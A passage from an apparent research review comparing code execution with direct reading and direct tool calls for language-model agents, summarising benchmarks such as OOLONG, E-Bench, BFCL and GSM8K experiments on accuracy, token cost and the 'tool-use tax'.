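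OOLONG-Pairs requires the model to check nearly every pair of entries and list the ones that qualify. Reading alone failed almost completely, even though the inputs are only a quarter as long. So the amount of work a question requires can matter more than the length of the text. Similarly, aggregation was harder than extraction in Kate and colleagues' test.

### Coding agents on long documents

Ordinary coding agents can do something similar without a special system. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, saved long texts as files and gave the agents only a question and the location of the files. The agents could search, open parts of a file or write programs. On five benchmarks, whose average input lengths ranged from 188,000 to three trillion tokens, the agents beat the best published results by an average of 17.3%.

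That figure averages relative improvements, and most of it comes from one benchmark. With the better of the two agents on each benchmark, the gain was about 55% on Oolong-Real, a set of questions about long transcripts, and 10% to 11% on three others. On LongBench, a varied set of questions about long documents, the agents scored slightly below the best published result.

LongBench is also where the agents wrote almost no code. Codex, running GPT-5, scored 61.5% there, while GPT-5 scored 61.0% when given the full text in its context (in overlapping sections if it was very long). Cao and colleagues conclude that these questions depend mainly on the model's ability to understand long text. Codex cost less, at $0.13 per question compared with $0.43, because it opened only part of each document. An agent can therefore save money on very long texts by searching first and reading what it finds,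 even if its answers don't improve.

On tasks that involved counting, the agents wrote much more code, and some of it replaced reading with rules. One agent had to find which user had the most contradictory pairs of sentences in a set of 1,772. It wrote a program that looked for words such as "no", "not" and "never", then added rules for mismatched quantities. A contradiction can contain none of these words, so the program has the same weakness as the keyword filter in Imankulov's news reader.

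In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) divide the work differently. In their system, a model reads every document and summarises whatever is relevant to the question. The model then rereads them all, because a detail may only make sense in light of another document. The system next organises the information into tables or other structures, which a coding agent uses to work out the answer. On two benchmarks of questions about large document collections, this system beat the strongest of nine others by 20 and 8 points. The nine included Recursive Language Models and Claude Code.

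Their example from *Dracula* shows why reading comes first. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm, and the captain's log ends with his plan to tie his hands to the wheel. A search for the captain's name would not find him in the newspaper, so a model has to connect the two accounts before a program can count the victims.

### Short inputs

Systems built for long texts lose their advantage on short ones. In Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's experiments, the Recursive Language Model outperformed GPT-5 alone only on texts longer than about 16,000 tokens. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) found that the method often did worse than reading the text directly below 131,000 tokens, a length that still fits in the models' context windows. The method helped more with searching code and structured data than with understanding documents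 or long conversations.

Alizadeh and colleagues improved the results by running eight programs for each question and choosing among them based on how much they agreed, how confident the model said it was, and how much it wrote. This method did better than plain reading on both short and long inputs. Some of the gain may come from having eight attempts.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Daren Wang, 2026) includes a small test that comes closest to extracting a visible value: models had to find a "magic number" hidden in irrelevant text. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 both found it every time by reading. When run as Recursive Language Models, they found it in 85% and 90% of cases, and DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. Each condition had only 20 questions and a single run, so the drops represent three and two wrong answers, which chance could explain much more easily than the increase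 in time.

Some failures occurred because models confused the program with the reply. On OOLONG questions of up to about 65,000 tokens, Kimi K2 sometimes returned a Python `print` statement instead of the answer, and its score fell from 86.6% to 60.0%. DeepSeek's score rose from zero to 42.1%, but Wang found that in the zero-scoring run it had reached the right answers and presented them in the wrong format.

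The oddest failure came when Wang let the copies of the model run code and call further copies. Asked for the magic numbers mentioned in the text, DeepSeek once replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it had learned in training. This answer had nothing to do with the text, which contained the number it needed but had been given to it only as a variable.

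## Solving the same problem in code and in words: two experiments

A model could read the answers to Kate and colleagues' extractive questions straight from the text. Two other experiments used problems such as puzzles, sums and planning tasks, where the model is given all the information it needs but has to work out the answer. In both, the researchers ran the models' programs in a real Python interpreter. Neither experiment asked a model just to pick out a visible value, so their evidence on unnecessary code steps is indirect, but they help explain where the benefit of code comes from.

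### Fourteen tasks in words and in code

In *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2025) chose 14 tasks that a program can in principle solve. Five are mathematical, including multiplying large numbers and Game 24, in which the model combines given numbers to make 24. The others involve logic, dates, counting letters in a word, stacking blocks and planning robot movements.

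The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8x7B on all the tasks, and o1-preview on five. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Each model received the same questions in several ways:

- with no further instruction;
- with an instruction to answer in text;
- with an instruction to answer in code, either directly or after reasoning step by step;
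- with the standard prompt from AutoGen, an agent framework, which suggests code for some steps and "language skill" for others;
- with OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which let the three GPT models choose when to run code.

When a model without the interpreter answered in code, the researchers ran its program for up to 30 seconds and took the output as the answer. For GPT-4o, which method had the higher success rate depended on the task.

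| Task (GPT-4o) | Told to use text | Told to use code | Free choice with interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 38% | 100% | 84% |
| Counting letters | 71% | 100% | 89% |
| Planning a robot's path | 44% | 71% | 54% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 80% | 82% | 79% |
| Logical deduction | 91% | 79% | 82% |
| Dates | 88% | 64% | 76% |
| Lifting boxes | 57% | 30% | 50% |
| Game 24 | 23% | 5% | 18% |

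GPT-4o did better with text on nine of the 14 tasks and better with code on the other five. One of the nine was block stacking, where it mostly answered in words even when told to use code. The two methods were almost equal overall because code was far better on multiplication, letters and paths. Across all six models, code averaged 77.2 and text 73.9, with each result scored relative to the best one for that task.

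### Why forcing code could lower accuracy

Some tasks are hard to write a program for. In the box-lifting task, the model assigns robots of different strengths to boxes of different weights and tries to lift them all in as few rounds as possible. In one case, GPT-4o wrote a program that never stopped running, while its answer in words was partly correct.

A program can also leave out part of the question. In one date problem, Jane quit her job on 20 March 2020, 176 days have passed since then, and the model has to give the date one year before today. GPT-4o answered correctly in words, but its program ignored the 176 days. Of the 14 tasks, the date task is the closest to reading a visible value, since the questions are short and the inference is simple. Chen and colleagues suggest that the format of code restricts how a model reasons. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before writing the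 program raised its score on dates from 64% to 72%, still below the 88% it reached in words.

Other programs computed almost nothing. *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives an example from Game 24 with the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13. GPT-4o settled on the equation (3 × 8) − (13 − 5) = 24 in words, then wrote a program that only calculated that expression and printed the result. The expression equals 16. A program that tried every order and combination of operations would have found solutions such as 5 × 8 − 13 − 3.

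Such a program is like a parser written to extract a value the model can already see, because the model has settled on the answer before the code runs. Running it could still have served as a check if the model had read the output, 16, and tried again. But in this set-up, the output went straight to the researchers as the answer.

The wording of the prompt affected which kind of program a model wrote. Both models answered every Game 24 problem in code under each of the prompts compared here, but their scores differed widely. GPT-4o solved 88% of the problems under the AutoGen prompt and 5% when told directly to use code. GPT-3.5 solved 92% with the interpreter and 6% when the researchers added an instruction to use code.

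### When models chose for themselves

Weaker models sometimes did better because they used the code interpreter more. In Game 24, GPT-4o never ran code when free to choose, and solved 18% of the problems. GPT-4o mini solved 62% and GPT-3.5 solved 92%, both using code throughout. In multiplication, GPT-4o correctly multiplied small numbers in words and very large ones with code, but it made mistakes on mid-sized numbers, where it often relied on words. The two weaker models scored 100%.

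Chen and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in the larger model. GPT-4o skipped code that would have helped, which is the opposite of running unnecessary code. The advantage was also limited to certain tasks. On dates, GPT-3.5 scored 25% with the interpreter and 53% when told to use text, and its average over all 14 tasks was also slightly lower with the interpreter. Newer models may be better at choosing when to use code. *E-Bench* (2026) found that they mostly reserve it for demanding tasks.

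### Combining the two methods

The most accurate strategy on average was to have a model answer once in text and once in code, then read both answers and write a final one. This scored 79.5, compared with 77.2 for code alone, but it used about 3,680 tokens per problem, compared with 680 for code alone. Text alone used about 1,020, so a short program often used fewer tokens than a long worked answer. The tests were mostly single exchanges with short prompts, so the counts exclude the tokens an agent uses when it repeatedly rereads a long context.

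Asking a model to rate its confidence in each method and use the higher-rated one worked well for GPT-4o but poorly for weaker models. It averaged 69.4, lower than the 72.8 for giving the question with no instruction.

Revising their answers helped models when they had new information. When the researchers ran the models' code and showed them the output before they revised, the average for the code prompt rose from 77.2 to 78.6. When models reconsidered their text answers without new information, the average fell from 73.9 to 70.1.

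In CodeSteer, a separate model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, prompts a larger model to use either code or words. It then accepts the larger model's answer or gives new guidance, for up to five rounds. In training, a correct answer in round *i* scored 15 − *i* and a wrong one −*i*, which favoured guidance that led to a correct answer in fewer rounds.

On 37 tasks, CodeSteer raised GPT-4o's average score from 53.3 to 86.4. Part of the gain came from a script that checks each program for features such as loops and calculations, and warns the guide if the program looks too simple to solve the problem. Without this script, the average was 77.3. The script would probably also flag a program that parses a value already visible to the model, even though the model should then just read the value rather than write a more elaborate program. CodeSteer's guide can switch to words, but its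 benchmark consists of puzzles that GPT-4o found hard, many of them well suited to code, so it offers little evidence on when to avoid code.

With the guidance, GPT-4o used an average of 4,693 tokens per problem, compared with 566 when it received only the question. A simpler version, in which a small trained model chose between code and text once at the start, scored 77.9 with 587 tokens. It achieved about three quarters of the improvement with almost no extra GPT-4o tokens, although these counts exclude the small model's tokens.

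In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen and Liu (2025) later trained a single 14-billion-parameter model to choose between code and words itself. Training raised its accuracy on 37 test tasks from 44.1% to 72.4%, slightly above that of GPT-4o with its interpreter.

### Writing a program without running it

A model that solves a problem with code differs in two ways from one that reasons in words. It writes its method as a program, and it leaves the steps to an interpreter. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes this as the model proposing a procedure and the harness executing it. Chen and colleagues' comparison changes both the form of the method and what carries it out, so it cannot show which change matters.

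Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, added a condition between the two. They tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,113 problems from 40 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic, sorting, searching graphs and finding the shortest tour of several cities. They ran each problem three times per model, in three ways:

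| Method | What the model writes | What produces the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Reasoning in words, with code forbidden | The model | 17.21% |
| Simulated code | A Python program, then a simulation of it in words | The model | 17.37% |
| Executed code | The same Python program | A Python interpreter | 48.84% |

Writing a program and simulating it improved accuracy by 0.15 points over reasoning in words, a difference that chance could easily explain. Running the same program improved it by 31.6 points. On these tasks, almost all the benefit of code came from running it.

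The size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Six hard optimisation tasks, such as planning tours, account for more than half of it. The interpreter could use libraries such as SciPy and PuLP, which can solve some of these problems with a single command. A model that simulates such a command must reproduce everything the library does, so some of the gain may come from the libraries. On ten other tasks, all three methods scored zero. These include sorting tasks, for which a correct program should be easy to write, so the zeros may be due to a problem with answer formats or grading.

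The advantage was smaller for newer models. On a sample of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in words, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code. Claude Opus 4.6 also did best with executed code, but its three scores cover 330, 158 and 138 problems, so they are not directly comparable.

Tong and colleagues also argue that reasoning in code loses nothing. In their mathematical model, a program and an explanation in words contain the same information relevant to the answer, but the words add irrelevant variation, such as different ways of phrasing a step. Code therefore never does worse than words in the model. This result depends on their assumption that the extra wording carries nothing useful, which is more plausible for sorting a list than for the date problem above.

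Tong and colleagues' experimental support for this is mixed. They had models translate programs back into words and then answer with the translation in the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy was 39.0% with the question alone, 52.0% with a translated program and 56.5% with reasoning originally written in words. They found no significant difference between the last two conditions across the models they tested, but Haiku was more accurate with the original reasoning in every version of the test.

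### When execution wins

Tong and colleagues use a simple decision model to compare running a program with simulating it. Let *c* be the probability that the program gives the right answer when run. Let *e* be the probability that the model's simulation goes wrong although the program is right, and *r* the probability that the model reaches the right answer although the program is wrong or fails. Then:

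advantage of running the program = *c* · *e* − (1 − *c*) · *r*

The first term is the share of problems where the model simulates the program incorrectly but executing it gives the right answer. The second is the share where the program is faulty but the model still answers correctly, perhaps by ignoring the program and answering directly from the question. In the experiment, the terms were 33.08% and 1.61%, so execution had an advantage of 31.47 percentage points over simulation.

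These figures imply that the models simulated correct programs wrongly about 68% of the time and recovered from faulty ones only about 3% of the time. Of the program failures, 70% were wrong answers that came without any warning, and the rest were errors or timeouts.

### Problems with many steps

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, varied the amount of work in a problem while keeping all the necessary information in the prompt. Each problem has a hidden formula with many terms. The prompt contains the terms found so far and 32 rows of example data, and the model must identify the next term. It does this by calculating what the known terms contribute to each row, removing that contribution, and looking for the three variables that explain what remains. There are 220 possible answers, so guessing succeeds about 0.45% of the time.

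The number of known terms, which the researchers call depth, determines how much the model has to calculate. With 15 known terms there are up to 480 contributions to work out, and with 255 there are up to 8,160. Two frontier models, Sol 5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, gave these results:

| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
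| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

At the shallowest depth, Sol did no better with code than without it, although ten problems are a small sample. At greater depths, both models almost always failed without code. The same kind of calculation can therefore come to need code just by getting longer.

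Koplow and colleagues also tested whether having a working program helps a model that can't run it. They first let two small Qwen3 models solve a problem with 31 known terms by running code. They then left the successful program and its output in the context, switched off execution, and gave the models new data for the next term. Each model could make one prediction and revise it up to three times. Over these attempts, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 0.2% to zero and the larger one's stayed at 0.4%, so neither did better than guessing.

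Running code did not always use more tokens. With 31 known terms, average token use was at most about 35% higher with tools than without. The larger Qwen3 models often used fewer tokens with tools, because the program replaced a long calculation in words.

### What this implies for visible values

If code helps mainly by carrying out many steps reliably, it should help little or not at all when the task is to read one short value. This is an inference, because neither Tong and colleagues nor Koplow and colleagues tested such a task.

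Suppose a model performs each step correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. It will complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, so perfect execution could raise its success rate by 63 percentage points. The possible gain is about 10 points for 100 steps and 0.1 points for a single step.

The decision model leads to the same conclusion when reading replaces simulation. If a language model reads a value almost perfectly, *e* is close to zero and there are almost no errors for execution to correct, so any mistake in the parser makes code the worse choice. Kate and colleagues' results for GPT-4o fit this pattern, since switching from reading to code lowered its accuracy on extractive questions and raised it on aggregation questions.

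Copying a long, repetitive string is an exception, because it takes many steps even though the string is a single value.

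## Code execution as the main tool: Code Mode, E-Bench-Code and coding agents

In the experiments above, models had everything they needed in a short prompt. Deployed agents usually have to collect their data first, from calendars, databases or code repositories, and one request can take dozens of tool calls. The case for letting an agent do nearly everything in code is strongest for this kind of work, because a program can fetch the data, filter it and pass it between tools, so the model reads only the result.

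### Keeping intermediate data out of the context

In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Programs called MCP servers offer agents tools, such as one that opens documents in Google Drive. In an article on code execution with MCP, Anthropic describes two ways the usual setup wastes tokens. Most software loads every tool's definition into the context at the start, which can take hundreds of thousands of tokens for an agent with thousands of tools. Every tool result also goes through the model, even when the model only has to pass it on.

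Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into Salesforce, a customer database. With direct calls, the transcript enters the context as an observation, and the model then writes it all out again in its call to Salesforce. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues also found that models can fail at this kind of long copying.

With code execution, the same task goes as follows:

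1. The harness presents each tool as a small file in a folder.
2. The agent lists the folder and opens only the files for the two tools it needs.
3. It writes a program that stores the transcript in a variable and passes the variable to Salesforce.
4. The program runs in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the system, and the model sees only what the program prints.

Anthropic reports that token use fell by 98.7% in a single example, from 150,000 to 2,000. It attributes the saving to loading only the necessary tool definitions, so an agent with few tools would save much less.

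Cloudflare's *Code Mode* describes the same pattern. The model receives one tool, which runs code, and the code can call all the other tools. If there are too many tools to list in advance, the code can search the catalogue and request details of the ones it needs.

The pattern also changes which code is necessary. In another of Anthropic's examples, a program fetches a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows, filters the rows and prints five. The filtering code is necessary here because the other rows never enter the context.

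Anthropic also offers the pattern to developers as programmatic tool calling. Checking whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets would normally take 20 rounds with the model and bring thousands of expense items into the context. With programmatic tool calling, one script can do all the lookups and filter the results. On web research benchmarks, Anthropic found that adding programmatic tool calling to basic search tools improved performance by an average of 11% and reduced input tokens by 24%.

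### A test with 42 workplace tools

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) compared code with direct JSON calls on 119 tasks in a simulated workplace. The workplace had 42 tools, covering areas such as billing, calendars and customer records. Rai set the main comparisons before running the tests, which used three open-weight models with extended reasoning switched off.

| Model | Success, direct calls | Success, code | Success, code without return formats | Tokens, direct calls | Tokens, code |
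|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Code used 70% to 90% fewer tokens per task. It clearly raised success for Qwen and Nemotron, but chance could explain Gemma's small gain.

The middle column comes from a follow-up in which Rai removed short notes on what each tool returns, for example whether the result is a list and what its fields are called. Without the notes, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with code than with direct calls. A model that calls a tool directly sees the format of the result before using it, whereas a model writing a program that chains several calls has to assume the format in advance. Kate and colleagues similarly found that models wrote their best parsers when the prompt contained the full response. Rai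 wrote the notes by hand and refined them on practice tasks, so the notes that come with real tools may help less.

Code saved more tokens as the number of tools grew. In a small test of ten tasks with 200 tools available, Qwen used about 148,000 tokens per task with direct calls and 7,800 with code. With 2,000 tools, the tool definitions alone overflowed the context window, so direct calls failed every time, while code solved nine of the ten tasks.

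Rai also tried choosing between code and JSON for each task. In these exploratory tests, no method of choosing did better than always writing code, with a fallback for when the code failed. This is a good argument for code as the default way to call tools, but it does not cover tasks that need no tool, because every task in the test required at least one.

### Fourteen models and the cost of small jobs

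*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* compared having a model write its function calls in JSON with having it write a Python script containing all of them. The comparison covered 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a benchmark of whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments.

Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with JSON, and two of the GPT-5.6 models gained 10.6 percentage points. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini lost between 20 and 27 points because they wrote the characters `\n` where their scripts needed real line breaks. Those losses brought the average for code across all 14 models down to 77.0%, slightly below the 78.6% average for JSON.

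Code helped most when a task needed many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 made up to 70 simultaneous JSON calls without missing any, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With code, its accuracy was still 100% at 100 calls. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 calls in either format, so not every model has this limit with JSON.

For small jobs, code used more tokens than JSON because the instructions for writing scripts take up more of the prompt. The two formats used the same number of tokens at about 26 calls. At 48 calls, JSON used 5,097 tokens and code used 3,535. An agent that needs one or two simple lookups may therefore use more tokens by writing a program, even if the program works.

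Adding irrelevant tools to the prompt, for a total of 128, lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points with JSON and raised it by 5.5 points with code. JSON was still more accurate, with an average of about 81% compared with 78% for code.

The accuracy scores in this experiment measure how well models write function calls but give little evidence of how well they use the results, because the functions only return the arguments they receive. In one task, the model has to find the circumference of a circle with a radius of 7 and use it as the side of a square. The circumference function returns only the radius, so the model's script calculates 2π × 7 itself and passes that on as the side length.

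Some models also skipped calls they didn't need. When asked which three countries in a list had the largest populations, they often answered from knowledge in their weights instead of looking up each country. The answers were correct, but the researchers had to score them separately because the test was meant to check whether the models made the calls.

### E-Bench with and without code

*E-Bench*, which researchers at Tencent and two universities published in July 2026, tests agents on longer tasks in which they have to use the results of earlier steps. Its 323 tasks take place in simulated versions of three Tencent products: a video game, a music service and a meeting planner. In one task, the agent has to pick colleagues by length of service, find the earliest hour when all of them are free, book the smallest suitable room and create a group chat. An attempt succeeds only if the final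 database matches the expected one exactly.

The researchers gave 11 models three attempts at each task. They then repeated the test as E-Bench-Code, which adds one tool for running Python. The code can call the product's ordinary functions but cannot query the database directly, so the agent still has to find the same information.

*E-Bench* found that all 11 models were more accurate and cost less to run when code was available. Average success rose from 54.6% to 63.9%, and costs fell by between 14% and 75%.

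| Model | Success, no code | Success, code available | Cost per task, no code | Cost per task, code available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 77.6% | $0.634 | $0.191 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 77.2% | $1.786 | $0.481 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 81.1% | $3.398 | $0.833 |
| Hy3 | 50.2% | 64.4% | $0.053 | $0.029 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.5% | 47.7% | $0.028 | $0.024 |

The average number of tool calls per task fell from 60.4 to 15.9. The amount of work fell by less than this, because a program that calls 20 functions counts as a single tool call. The number of turns, meaning rounds with the model, fell less, from 14.9 to 9.9.

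Code raised scores by 10.6 points on tasks that involved filtering by several conditions and by 7.6 points on tasks that required exact judgements about limits or rankings. The researchers conclude that code takes over computation more than reasoning, but a three-point difference is modest evidence, especially since one task can belong to several categories.

### How often models chose code

The researchers sorted each model's tasks by whether the model had used code in all three attempts, in some or in none. Claude Opus 4.8 used code in every attempt on 99% of tasks, Grok 4.5 on 95% and Kimi K3 on 94%. Gemini 3.5 Flash used code in every attempt on every task, and GPT-5.5 used it at least once on every task.

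On tasks where a model never used code, its costs and success were nearly the same as without the option. These were mostly easy tasks that needed few calls. On tasks where models sometimes used code, average success rose from 52.5% to 57.7%, and calls fell from 32.7 to 24.3. The tasks where models always used code were the most demanding, and on these, success rose and calls fell by large amounts.

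The researchers conclude that models use code selectively, on demanding tasks. This fits Seed 2.1 Pro, MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which all used only ordinary calls on a sizeable number of tasks, but not the models near the top of the ranking, which used code on almost every task. Grok 4.5 avoided code entirely on only two tasks and Kimi K3 on six, too few to compare with the tasks where they used it.

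The near-identical results on tasks without code are also less informative than they seem, because a model that ignores the code tool works in much the same way whether or not the tool is there. They do suggest that having the tool available did little harm on these tasks, unlike in *When Tools Get in the Way*, where models failed many questions once they had a tool they didn't need. But they can't show whether using code on those easy tasks would have made the results worse, or whether Opus 4.8 wasted tokens by using code on nearly all of them. To find out, the researchers would have had to make the same model solve the same easy tasks with and without code.

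### Claude Code and Codex with a single code tool

Yang and colleagues did control which tools an agent could use. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each with three sets of tools:

- the agent's usual tools for searching, reading and editing files and running commands;
- a command line and tools for reading, but none for editing;
- a single tool, `execute_code`, which runs Python or shell commands and keeps variables between calls.

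The agents worked on 93 computation tasks, such as processing data and writing algorithms, and on 100 repairs to existing software, with three runs per task. The table compares the single tool with the cheaper of the other two tool sets. Costs are corrected for how much of the opening prompt was already in the provider's cache.

| Tasks | Agent | Cost | Input tokens | Output tokens | Pass rate (points) |
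|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | −24.6% | −33.6% | −2.9% | 0.0 |
| Computation | Codex | −6.7% (not significant) | −15.8% | −2.7% | +2.5 |
| Repairs | Claude Code | +14.4% (not significant) | +26.0% | +39.9% | −1.7 |
| Repairs | Codex | −19.9% | −24.8% | −0.7% | +0.3 |

None of the differences in pass rate was statistically significant. This fits the idea that tools with overlapping abilities have little effect on accuracy, since an agent can search, read and edit files with code alone. The differences in cost have separate explanations.

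On computation tasks, Claude Code was cheaper with the single tool in 85 of 93 cases. Yang and colleagues attribute the saving to combining the work into fewer, larger programs, which depends on the tool keeping its variables between calls. Codex was cheaper with the single tool in only 48 of the 93 cases, and they regard its average saving as within the noise.

On repairs, Claude Code had to write a Python script for every change to a file because it no longer had its dedicated editing tool. It produced about 40% more output tokens, and the increase tended to be larger for longer edits. Failed attempts also ran long, which added input tokens. On the 49 repairs that Claude Code usually solved with each of the three sets of tools, the difference in cost shrank from 14.4% to 4.1%, although it still produced 44% more output.

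Codex made almost the same number of model calls per repair with the single tool as with its usual tools (18.0 compared with 18.2), so its saving came from reading less text on each call. It often combined several searches in one script and used code to limit what the script printed. In one repair to Django, a web framework, a broad keyword search with the usual tools returned about 40,000 characters, the maximum allowed. With the single tool, Codex ran a narrower search that returned 1,514 characters. Typical outputs were about as long as with the usual tools, so the saving came mainly from avoiding a few very long ones.

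This suggests using code to trim an output before it enters the context, rather than to parse a value the agent can already see. A few extra lines of trimming code can save tokens on every later call, but they save none if the full output is already in the context.

All three sets of tools allowed the agents to run code, so the experiment compares one tool with several, not code with reading. With only `execute_code`, agents had to run code even to open a file. The limits were also stricter for Claude Code, where Yang and colleagues could switch tools off. They had to instruct Codex not to use its editing tool, and it still used the tool in fewer than 1% of cases.

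### Robots that check their own movements

Code can also save an agent from looking at every intermediate result in a physical task. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots on 700 task instances, such as putting a pot on a stove. In one version, the model directly called functions for moving, gripping and locating objects, and each movement automatically returned camera images. In the other, it wrote Python that combined the same functions and checked whether each movement had worked, and it received images only when its code requested them.

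The code version succeeded on 71.7% of instances, while direct calls succeeded on 63.1%. On the instances both solved, code reduced the average number of model calls from 17.0 to 8.7, input tokens from 788,000 to 276,000 and cost from $1.63 to $0.74. In one run, a single program replaced four model calls. It calculated where to place a bowl, lowered and released it, and would have requested an image only if the task had remained unfinished.

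Showing the model fewer images did not produce these gains by itself. On one of the benchmarks, Si and colleagues changed the direct-call version to return images only on request, too. Its success rate fell from 83.0% to 68.5%, and it used about as many tokens as before on the instances that all versions solved. An agent that sees less needs another way to check the outcome, and in the code version the program could do some of that checking.

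Part of the higher success rate came from the limit on model calls. Of the 96 instances that only the code version solved, the direct-calling version had reached this limit in 52. The savings were smaller on short tasks, where a separately trained movement model often carried out most of the task. When failed attempts are included, the two versions cost about the same on these tasks.

A robot's surroundings change with every movement, so its programs mostly measure new values. The study is therefore good evidence for using code to control many dependent actions, but this situation is very different from using code to extract a value that the model can already read.

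### What whole-task results can hide

These studies report accuracy and cost for whole tasks, and none of them separates necessary code steps from unnecessary ones. In E-Bench, the average saving of five turns per task is net of any turns the agents wasted. Needless parsing could be common among agents that write a lot of code without showing up in such a figure, because their long programs save so much elsewhere.

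The studies also compare code mainly with other ways of calling tools. When a value is already in the context, the alternative is to make no call. Testing code against that alternative would mean finding the steps in the agents' runs where code returned something already in the context, then continuing from each of those points with the code tool switched off. Rai and Yang and colleagues have released records of their runs, which would at least make it possible to count such steps.

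### When the makers recommend direct calls

The companies that promote code execution recommend it only for some tasks. Cloudflare advises direct calls for simple tasks with a small, fixed set of tools, and code for large tool catalogues and for work that involves loops, filtering or calls that depend on one another. Anthropic points out that running a model's code safely requires a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, and advises developers to weigh these requirements against the savings.

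OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* is more specific, recommending code for stages where the sequence of steps is predictable and a program can return a smaller result. It recommends direct calls when one call is enough, when the model has to judge each result afresh, or when an action needs approval. It also recommends them for evaluating meaning and for adaptive searches, in which each result should influence the next decision. Choosing stories for Imankulov's news reader required evaluating meaning, but the agent left it to a keyword filter.

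Under the same advice, the agent would fetch the flight notice with one direct call and read the landing time from the result. The advice covers how to obtain information, so it doesn't address whether an agent should run code on a notice already in its context.

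## The tool-use tax: accuracy lost when tools are added

An unnecessary tool call can reduce a model's accuracy as well as use extra tokens. The "tool-use tax" is the accuracy a model loses by working through a tool-calling format, apart from what the tool itself contributes. In May 2026, the researchers who coined the term measured this loss on word problems with all the numbers given in the prompt. Their tool was a calculator, not a code interpreter, so the models wrote arithmetic expressions rather than programs.

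The problems came from GSM8K. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total. The model can add 48 and 24 in words, so a calculator call offers almost nothing beyond in-context reasoning. The call is close to an unnecessary code step, although the model still has to work out the answer rather than read it directly from the problem.

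The tests covered 500 problems, each in its original form and in four versions with added sentences. In a problem about Natalia's sales, for example, the added sentences described other people's sales or rumours about hers. The tests also included 357 HotPotQA questions, which require a model to combine facts from several passages. For these questions, the tool retrieved evidence.

| Model | GSM8K, plain reasoning | GSM8K, tool agent | HotPotQA, plain reasoning | HotPotQA, tool agent |
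|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.72% | 76.60% | 87.06% | 86.44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.44% | 52.08% | 74.79% | 72.32% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.40% | 75.76% | 84.15% | 83.03% |

Adding a calculator lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 14 to 33 points. The researchers' error counts imply that about 950 of Qwen3-4B's 2,500 answers changed from right to wrong with the calculator, while about 120 changed from wrong to right. The corresponding counts were about 460 and 70 for Qwen3-32B, and about 410 and 55 for GPT-4.1-mini.

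On HotPotQA the losses were at most 2.5 points. The researchers suggest that one disrupted step can make a multi-step calculation wrong, whereas a model can often answer a factual question from partial evidence or what it already knows.

### Splitting the loss into three parts

To find where the accuracy went, the researchers ran each model under four conditions:

1. The model reasons step by step without a tool.
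2. The prompt takes the style of a tool-calling agent, but there is still no tool.
3. The model calls a calculator that returns a useless stub instead of a result.
4. The calculator works.

The difference between the first two conditions is the cost of the format. The step from the second to the third gives the cost of the calling protocol, and the step from the third to the fourth gives the benefit of real execution. Qwen3-4B scored 85.44%, 84.84%, 30.64% and 52.08% in the four conditions, so its sum is:

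- format: 84.84 − 85.44 = −0.60
- protocol: 30.64 − 84.84 = −54.20
- execution: 52.08 − 30.64 = +21.44
- net: −0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36

| Model | Format | Protocol | Execution | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |

On this account, the calculator improves accuracy, but the protocol reduces it by more. Yang and colleagues adopted this framework to compare coding agents' tools.

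### What the stub calculator adds to the figures

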